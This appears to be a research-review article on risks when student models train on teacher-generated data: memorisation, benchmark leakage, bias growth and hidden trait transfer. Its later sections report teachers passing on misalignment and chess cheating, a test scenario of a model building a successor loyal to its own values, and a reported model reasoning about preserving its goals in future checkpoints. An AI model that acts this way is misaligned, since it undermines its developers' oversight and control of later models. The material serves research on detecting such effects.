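A small trial of pruning used text that was 70% contaminated. Removing up to 60% of the text, starting with the highest scores, didn't improve the student model, which learned the test facts even without pruning. Removing 75% deleted genuine documents, and with one kind of contamination the student's recall fell from eight facts to six.

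Even a much better detector would leave some generated text behind. Suppose a model wrote a third of the pages, and the detector removes 80% of those and 5% of the human ones. About 10% of the remaining pages would still be model-written. The detector would also remove repetitive human writing, such as contracts, more often than other human writing, because it is more likely to resemble generated text.

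## Telling learning from copying the predecessor's output

Filtering decides which examples reach the student, but a student can learn even a perfectly filtered set by heart. Memorisation means reproducing particular training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. When a teacher model wrote the examples, this can happen in three ways:

- The student repeats the teacher's own sentences.
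- The student repeats real text that it never saw in the original, because the teacher had memorised the text and wrote it out again. This is inherited memorisation.
- The teacher has seen the questions in a test, and they reach the student through the teacher's output. The student's score on that test then overstates its ability.

Developers can check for sentences copied from the teacher by searching a dataset they already have. Inherited text and leaked questions are harder to trace because the originals are in the teacher's training data, which developers often can't inspect.

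### When 10,000 examples contain only 1,000

Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 exercises, but only 1,000 are distinct, each appearing in ten slightly different wordings. A developer who trains the student for three epochs expects it to see each exercise three times, but it effectively sees each one 30 times. Uneven repetition is worse, because if 100 distinct exercises fill half the set, each of them appears 50 times, or 150 times over three epochs.

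A drop in the Vendi score measures the lost variety. If rewordings count as identical and different exercises as unrelated, the score is 10,000 when every exercise is different, 1,000 when each appears in ten versions, and 600 in the uneven case.

A model memorizes a passage almost as well from near-copies as from exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then measured how often a score based on the model's loss ranked a planted passage ahead of an unseen one, where guessing gives 50%. The score did so 59% of the time for passages planted once, 90% for ten exact copies, and 87% for ten versions with up to four tokens changed.

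A random validation set doesn't reveal memorisation. If the developer holds out a tenth of the 10,000 exercises, the chance that a held-out exercise has no copy in the training set is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so a student that had only memorised the training set would still do well. The developer has to group the copies and hold out whole groups.

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which deduplication cut unprompted memorisation about tenfold. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that text with at least 408 copies in the original data remained easier to extract after deduplication, possibly because the filter had missed near-copies.

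A student model can memorise its training data and still learn from it, so developers need to test for copying and for ability separately. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 long worked solutions for 128 epochs and another on 51,200 solutions for one epoch. Both took the same number of training steps, but the model trained on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 points higher on competition maths and science questions. Its gains levelled off only when it had memorised the whole set. Nobody has yet explained why the repetition helped.

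### Image models that drift towards copying

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, followed copying over many generations of image models. They trained a diffusion model on 32,768 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, had it generate the same number of images, trained a new model from scratch on those alone, and repeated the process. To measure copying, they took each generated image x, found the nearest image z in that model's training set D, and averaged the distances:

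$$\text{GS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\;\min_{z\in D}\,\kappa(x,z)$$

Here G is the set of generated images and κ is the distance between two images. A high generalisation score means the model generates new images, and a score near zero means it reproduces its training images. The score fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next, and faster when the starting set was smaller. When the starting set had only 1,024 photographs, the first model was already copying.

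The training set stayed the same size within each run, so a shortage of images can't explain the decline. Shi and colleagues looked instead at the entropy of each training set, which they estimated from the distance ε(x) between each image and its nearest neighbour in the same set:

$$\hat H = C + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{x\in D}\ln \varepsilon(x)$$

N is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions, and C is constant for a fixed N. The estimate dropped sharply over the generations because the images gathered into many tight clusters. The clusters still covered roughly the original range, so the variance fell only slightly. A developer who tracked only variance, as in the bell-curve example, would have missed most of the change.

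Across all dataset sizes and generations, the entropy of a training set correlated strongly (0.91) with the logarithm of the next model's generalisation score. Part of this correlation probably comes from how the two quantities are measured, since both are nearest-neighbour distances. If a model copied nothing and drew new images from exactly the distribution of its training set, its images would be about as far from the training images as those are from one another. A tightly clustered training set would therefore give a low score even without copying. The 1,024-photograph run is clearer evidence of copying, because real photographs are rarely near-duplicates. In the later generations of the larger runs, a low score could mean either copying or faithful learning of repetitive data.

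### Selecting for entropy

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose choosing training images that are far apart. Their greedy method starts with one random image, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest selected image is farthest away. If the candidates were the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, and the method started at 0, it would add 20 and then 10, skipping the near-copies.

The method worked best when the candidates included all earlier data. In one such run, the generated images had an FID (a standard measure of error, where lower is better) of 44.7 in the eighth round, compared with 75.7 with random selection. Much of this gain probably came from finding real photographs, which stand apart from the clusters of generated ones. On a dataset of faces, 65% of the images selected in the eighth round were real, while random selection would have included 12.5%.

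Selecting for variety also helped when there were no real images to select. When each model generated twice as many images as needed, keeping the most spread-out 80% gave an error of 38.2, compared with 49.5 for keeping everything. Keeping only the most spread-out 20% raised the error to 56.0.

Nobody knows how well this would work for text. Shi and colleagues leave language to future work and warn that the greedy method is slow and can spread the data too widely. Selecting for distance would also favor garbled sentences, because they are far from other text, so a developer would need to remove faulty text first.

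### What language models copy from their teachers

The closest evidence on language models covers a single round of distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two smaller students, one to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages and the other on the teacher's continuations of each passage's first 50 tokens. They also trained a baseline model of the students' size directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

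| Model | Passages memorised | Inherited from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (12B) | 0.33% | – |
| Baseline (1.4B), real text | 0.17% | – |
| Student (1.4B), teacher's probabilities | 0.07% | 18 |
| Student (1.4B), teacher's text | 0.07% | 50 |

The last column counts passages that both teacher and student had memorised but the baseline had not. The students inherited only 1% to 3% of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Most of what the students memorised was repetitive, easily compressed text that the baseline had memorised too.

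Results from translation models are less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations instead of the original human ones. The two matched for only 18.4% of sentences, so the students saw only that share of the human translations. They still reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations than a baseline trained on all of them. When given only part of a sentence, the students also produced a complete memorised translation 57% more often than the baseline did.

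Of the translations that students completed in this way, 41% came from the original human text and 59% were the teacher's own. Given "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student added "Republik" and the name of a website, AmarillasLatinas.net, which it had learned from the teacher's translation of the full line. The teacher did not add the website when given the same fragment.

The two studies may disagree partly because the translation teachers passed on far more original text. The studies also measured different things. Borkar and colleagues compared the students' output only with the real passages, so their figures don't show how often a student repeats the teacher's own sentences.

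Exact matching also misses much inherited text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models often write close copies of their own fine-tuning examples. One model produced a multiple-choice question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 that was in its training data, with the same answer (5,184) and working but different wrong options. Character matching scored the two versions' similarity at 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while an embedding model scored it at 0.99. They estimate that character matching undercounts such copies at least tenfold. A student trained on this output therefore trains partly on the teacher's fine-tuning data.

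### Feeding one model its own output

In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) use a loop like the one behind model collapse to detect training data, but they don't retrain the model. They give it a sample, feed its output back as the next input, and repeat. Samples from the training data stay close to where they started, while unseen samples drift away.

In small image models, unseen images moved 1.5 to 2 times as far as training images, and over 90% of the unseen images ended up closer to the training set than they began. In a test with a larger image model, the researchers hid 60% of each image before starting the loop. The final image matched its original better than it matched any of ten other images of the same class for 31% of training images but only 7% of unseen ones, compared with 9% expected by chance.

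For text, the model continues a passage while the program drops the oldest tokens, until none of the original remains. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, adding drift measurements to the best existing test raised the average share of training passages it detected in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, from 18.4% to 24.3% across seven kinds of text. The new share ranged from about three quarters of maths exercises to around 6% of posts from the Hacker News forum, so a negative result for a single passage is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

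The test could help a developer find out whether a student has retained particular documents from its teacher's training data. But Łapacz and Pawlak tested each model only on its own training data, and calibrating their method requires some text known to be in that data and some the model has not seen.

### Test questions that arrive through the teacher

In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed that a student can gain from test answers it has never seen. They trained a small teacher on the answers to the science test GPQA. A two-layer student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on a separate set of medical exam questions. It scored 73.9% on GPQA, while the same kind of model without the contaminated teacher scored 25.8%, about what guessing gives. A student with 3 billion parameters scored only 39.4%. These students learned from probabilities, so the experiment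 doesn't show how much would leak through written text.

Training text can contain reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of OLMo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are examples that are worded differently from a test problem but could teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

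The effect of training on benchmark data varies with the training stage and how much is used. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning on a mix that contained three copies of six benchmarks raised the average score on them from 42.5 to 53.3. *Gaperon* (2025) reports smaller gains than expected from adding test data late in pretraining. Its model needed a mix with 16% benchmark data to match Qwen2-7B.

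### Four checks for copying

The easiest check is to search for overlap among the student's output, the teacher's generated text, the benchmarks, and as much of the teacher's training data as is available. Niklaus and colleagues looked for shared runs of ten tokens between their rewritten web pages and their benchmarks, and flagged at most 0.057% of the pages. This rules out widespread verbatim leakage, but it can miss paraphrased leakage because rewriting changes the wording by design. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on semantic duplicates they had already found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

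Comparing embeddings finds more matches, but someone has to judge them. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) used this method on a generated curriculum in five subjects and found close matches for at most 0.28% of samples. The closest matches covered topics that anyone studying the subject would encounter. Overlap searches also miss the subtler contamination described in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025), where generated examples share only a benchmark's pattern of reasoning.

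Next, the developer can measure the average distance between the student's outputs and their nearest training examples, and compare it with the same distance for held-out text from the same teacher. Shi and colleagues' score lacks this baseline. Suppose the held-out text averages 0.30. If the student's outputs also average 0.30, they are no closer to the training data than new text from the teacher would be. If they average 0.12, the student is probably copying.

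An average distance can hide a few exact copies, so the developer should also check the smallest distances. Comparing outputs only with training data also misses text that the model invented and keeps repeating. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, therefore also measures how close generated images are to one another, and calls those that resemble other outputs but no training image "spurious".

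To tell whether a score is genuine, the developer needs problems written after the teacher, and any other model that contributed or judged data, finished training. A test that is still private also works, but distances and overlap searches do not. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning on synthetic problems raised scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two tests adapted from public sources, and by 5.7 on a private one. The similar gains suggest that leaked questions were not the main cause.

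New problems may be harder or easier than old ones, so a drop in score doesn't prove contamination. They may also closely resemble old problems, and testing on them doesn't reveal whether the student model reproduces its teacher's text elsewhere.

The last check is to change known problems so that the answer changes too. In SOAR's garden-path problem, changing the garden from 15 by 8 metres to 12 by 9 changes the answer from 50 square metres to 46. A student that still answers 50 is probably recalling the original. But a student can pass this check by learning the template. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, including the one left out of training, but barely changed on a related set of detective puzzles.

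Spiesberger and colleagues also found gains with fewer reworded puzzles. When they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with such puzzles, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than the same models trained without them. They therefore recommend reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. Their detective puzzles did not meet this standard, since OLMo 3 scored 28% on them and guessing would score 24%. The second test was more suitable in programming, where practice on reworded MBPP problems raised the model's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, so some of what it learned carried over to a different test.

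## Checking which traits the student inherits from the teacher

A teacher can pass on a preference, a bias or a bad habit through data unrelated to it, so the checks for copying, which look for matching text or questions, won't detect it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too.

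### How a preference travels through numbers

The teacher in these experiments is usually an ordinary model with a system prompt, an instruction placed at the start of every input. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told the teacher to love one thing and think about it all the time. The teacher then saw a few random numbers, such as 37, 24, 71 and 51, and had to add ten more. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and collected 100,000 examples per teacher. To make the students, they fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the system prompt. When the teacher loved cats, its students named a cat in 42% of their answers to "What animal do you love?", compared with 8% for the original model.

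The effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting with its default system prompt. Amjith's owl students named owls only 9% of the time. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Llama 3.1 named the teacher's animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

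Cloud's team found that a student trained on number sequences written by its teacher can pick up the teacher's favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but appeared for only four animals in an open Qwen model. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and a misaligned teacher passed on its misaligned behaviour. Other models that examined the data could not identify the trait, and shuffling the numbers removed the effect. Nothing transferred when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

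*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three researchers from that team, tested more complicated traits. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating.

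Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have learned about elsewhere. They removed digits and task-related words from the student's training data. The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line fit. It learned to predict the outputs only when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Training on the text alone taught it just the answer format. The French and chess students also learned from probabilities, so these results apply more directly to distillation in the technical sense than to ordinary fine-tuning on text.

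### Why the starting weights matter

Some algebra shows why a shared base model helps. Suppose one small step of training on owl-loving text changes the teacher's weights by d. Let J describe how sensitive the model's number-writing is to each weight. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If a student starts from the original weights and takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and learning rate η, its weights move by

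$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s\cdot d = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step s therefore never goes against the teacher's change d. Because d points directly towards a lower loss on owl-loving text, any step with a positive s · d lowers that loss, even though the student was trained only on numbers. Suppose d = (0.3, 0.4), J = (2, −1) and η = 0.1. The outputs differ by 0.2, and the student moves by (0.04, −0.02). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but s · d is 0.004, so its loss on owl-loving text still falls slightly.

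A student with different starting weights has a different J, and a different direction in its weights corresponds to owls, so the product isn't guaranteed to be positive. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, so it doesn't apply when the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

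### Three explanations from 2026

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation of how students inherit traits that covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations (the values it computes internally) to push its behaviour in a particular direction, such as towards cats. They found that a system prompt about cats acts much like such a vector. The vector also has side effects on everything else the model writes, including which digits it uses most often. Filtering removes any mention of cats but not the side effects, and the student reproduces these side effects by learning a similar vector.

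To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but kept the system prompt. Nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed over half of its new preference. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. The vectors for four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) could not steer the model at all, and none of those four preferences transferred.

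Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small correction to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have. As the rank increased, transfer rose and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training did so only 12.9% of the time without it.

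The third account is that the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the model's weights, not a meaningful association such as cats having nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights and using the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should mask meaningful associations but create more accidental ones, which the teacher and student would share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports the account but doesn't prove that the same kind of accident causes the effect in a model without added noise.

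Blank and colleagues also think the side effects are meaningless and specific to a model. The two teams mainly disagree about whether a single vector explains what students learn from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector directly on such a teacher's numbers, and it failed to transfer the preference. The teams ran their main vector tests on different models, which may explain the disagreement. A single vector is probably not enough for skills. In the neural-network task, a vector fitted to the task matched the student on familiar kinds of input, but on unfamiliar ones it explained 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

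### What the explanations predict for full-scale training

If subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, it should not occur when a developer trains all of a model's weights. The steering account predicts weak transfer at most in this case, and Blank and colleagues found none when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If accidental links are the cause, LoRA's rank shouldn't matter in itself, and transfer remains possible whenever the teacher and student start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe used only LoRA, so they did not test training all the weights.

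When full training fails to pass the teacher's trait to the student, that is only mildly reassuring, because the data can still carry the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could recover the teacher's trait from datasets that had not changed the student's preferences. The effect became stronger when they added extra tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers, and it even appeared in models that had shown no sign of it.

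These experiments also used far smaller and narrower datasets than real pipelines do. But real pipelines often meet the condition that the teacher and student share a base model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 started from the same base model as the checkpoints that generated its training data.

### Transfer between models, through scores and into images

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's blocks the transfer of animal preferences through numbers, but it doesn't block every hidden effect. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. They also selected existing preference data by how well it agreed with a trait prompt, and the effects carried over to different student models. Most of Ye and colleagues' datasets with surprising side effects also produced them in different student models.

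A teacher can influence a student without writing any of its training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model passed a trait to a student trained with GRPO through the judge's scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. Pipelines that use a copy of the student as its verifier could therefore transfer traits this way.

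Amjith and colleagues showed that a trait learned from numbers can also affect pictures. Their students were vision-language models, the same kind of model that the image generator Qwen-Image uses to process its prompts. When a student of a teacher that favoured cats processed the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students of teachers that favoured a colour had almost no effect on the colours in pictures. The researchers traced this difference to the generator, where a small shift across the whole prompt can change which animal is drawn, while a colour depends mostly on one word.

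The students often learned which topic the teacher had feelings about, but not whether those feelings were positive or negative. When the teacher hated cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. But this varied by trait. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

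### Bias that grows over generations

Unlike a liking for owls passed on through lists of numbers, a teacher's social biases are present in what it writes, though they may go unnoticed in any one text. If each student exaggerates them slightly, the biases can grow over generations because the errors add up in the same direction.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. For five more rounds, the model generated new biographies and was trained on them. In the seeded version it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the few-shot version it was given three real examples. Some runs kept training the latest model, while others restarted from the same model each round.

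The bias test had the model choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The model's accuracy for men was compared with its accuracy for women in each of 28 professions, and the bias score was the root mean square of the 28 differences, in percentage points.

| Round of training | Human text only | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
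|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 6 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

In the human-text column, which is the control, repeated training on real biographies did not increase the gap, so the generated text probably caused the increase in the other columns. For nurses in the seeded, continued run, the model's accuracy was 9 points lower for men than for women after the first round and 43 points lower after the last.

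Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of model collapse appear, but the evidence for that order is weaker. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1 to 33.8 by round 5 of the seeded, continued run, but they also fell to 34.6 with human text alone, so most of that loss came from repeated training on a narrow dataset. Perplexity improved, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which is a poor test of how well the model predicts human writing.

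Bias doesn't always keep growing. In the few-shot, continued run, the bias gap returned almost to its starting level, perhaps because the model was getting worse at the task. By then the model's MMLU score was 24.6, about what guessing gives. These results come from one small model, one dataset and one kind of bias.

### Documents written to shape a model's character

Developers can also use generated text to shape a student's behaviour on purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

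For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted well. Another model was trained on documents in which the AI acted badly. Six language models wrote the documents in formats including news stories, research papers and science fiction. The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a tempting bad one. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

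| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters most, because each test question in the left-hand column had thousands of documents written about similar situations. The benefit of good examples carried over to questions without such documents, but the harm from bad examples didn't.

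All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model given good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models become what they read about. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most 4 points.

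A more capable model may recognise such documents as fabricated, because about 7.5 million texts in which an AI always makes the right choice have an obvious common purpose. The model could learn to predict them well without concluding anything about how it should act, or could conclude that its developers want to influence it. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle this, but repeating them at several larger sizes would help show whether the benefit shrinks. The existing test also asks a model only to choose between two described actions, which is easier than behaving well during a long task.

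### Teachers with aims for their successors

In one test question from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model must design its own successor. It can choose a successor that follows the developers' goals, or one that appears to follow them but is loyal to the model's own values. A teacher that writes training data has some of the same power, since it chooses the examples, the wording and which answers look good.

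The research agenda *Supervising AIs improving AIs* (2023) addresses the broader problem of keeping models aligned when they train themselves or other models. Traits may persist even if no model intends it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence future models' behaviour.

The LessWrong forum essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later checkpoints, and describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked to, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same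 reasoning could preserve bad goals.

That report shows that such reasoning can arise unprompted. It doesn't show that the reasoning changed any later model. The reasoning concerned GLM-5.3's own training, so the report also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would slant data written for another model. Developers could test whether a teacher does this by telling one copy that its text will train its successor and another that its text is for a different purpose, then comparing students trained on each set.

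It is also unclear how much a teacher could deliberately influence its student. The generator that embedded a QR code in its student's weights needed 200 rounds of measured feedback. A teacher without such feedback might still influence its student by ordinary means, such as choosing examples that favour one view.

### Testing the student

The simplest check is to compare the student with its base model on traits that the training data was not meant to change. A second student, trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts, shows how much of any difference comes from fine-tuning in general. Dubiński and colleagues used this control for a teacher trained to count letters in text. Training on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its students' letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the control student scored 26.6%.

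This check finds only the traits the developer thinks to measure. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), when a teacher liked emerald, its students' liking for green sometimes increased more than their liking for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests, a trait other than the teacher's increased most. The developer should therefore measure groups of related traits, both with the system prompt used in training and with others. Even that could miss the French student's behaviour, which appears only with women's names.

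Amjith and colleagues instead read the trait from the change in the student's weights. Their method, the weight lens, scores each of 12,688 English words by how strongly the change points towards the model's internal representation of that word. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method also worked for colours, which barely showed in the pictures. But the traits were simple concepts with short names, and most of the students had learned little else. A tendency to cheat only when nobody is checking has no short name, and after ordinary training it would be mixed with thousands of other changes.

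### Changing the teacher

A developer can also choose a teacher from another model family. There is good evidence that this helps prevent preferences from passing through number data, but much less for data on broad subjects, where some traits have crossed between models. It doesn't protect against biases in the text itself. Two models with different names may also be too closely related. In tests by Blank and colleagues, for instance, steering vectors from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think each helped predict the other model's trait-influenced text.

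Developers can also intervene during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tracks how far a student moves along the direction of a trait and uses this measure to control training. The developer has to know which trait to track.

### Tracing a trait back to the data

Verifiers that check only content will pass a list of numbers that shows no visible sign of the trait, so Hu and colleagues look for the hidden cause of the data. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then in theory no other system prompt makes the teacher's data more probable. Their method, SALVE, therefore searches for the prompt that best predicts the dataset. It first replaces the system prompt with a block of adjustable numbers and optimises them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then has the model put the result into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

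A prompt-recovery method was run five times on number lists from each of four teacher models that each favored an animal, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One of the prompts began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Another method, in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, never named the animal.

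Developers can use SALVE to detect traits a student might inherit before they train it, and the method also worked on real preference data selected to encourage flattery or misaligned behaviour. But the theory assumes a prompted teacher with unfiltered output, and each number dataset came from one teacher with one strong preference. For a large mixture of data, the best prompt might describe the main subject and omit a trait present in only a small part of the data.

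The gradients that the data produces in the original model may also provide evidence. Hadley and Gultepe found that these gradients pointed partly towards the teacher's preferred animal when a steering vector had created the preference, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. They found no such signal when the teacher had been prompted. Even in the successful cases, they already had a vector for each candidate animal, and they doubt that they could have identified the trait without one.
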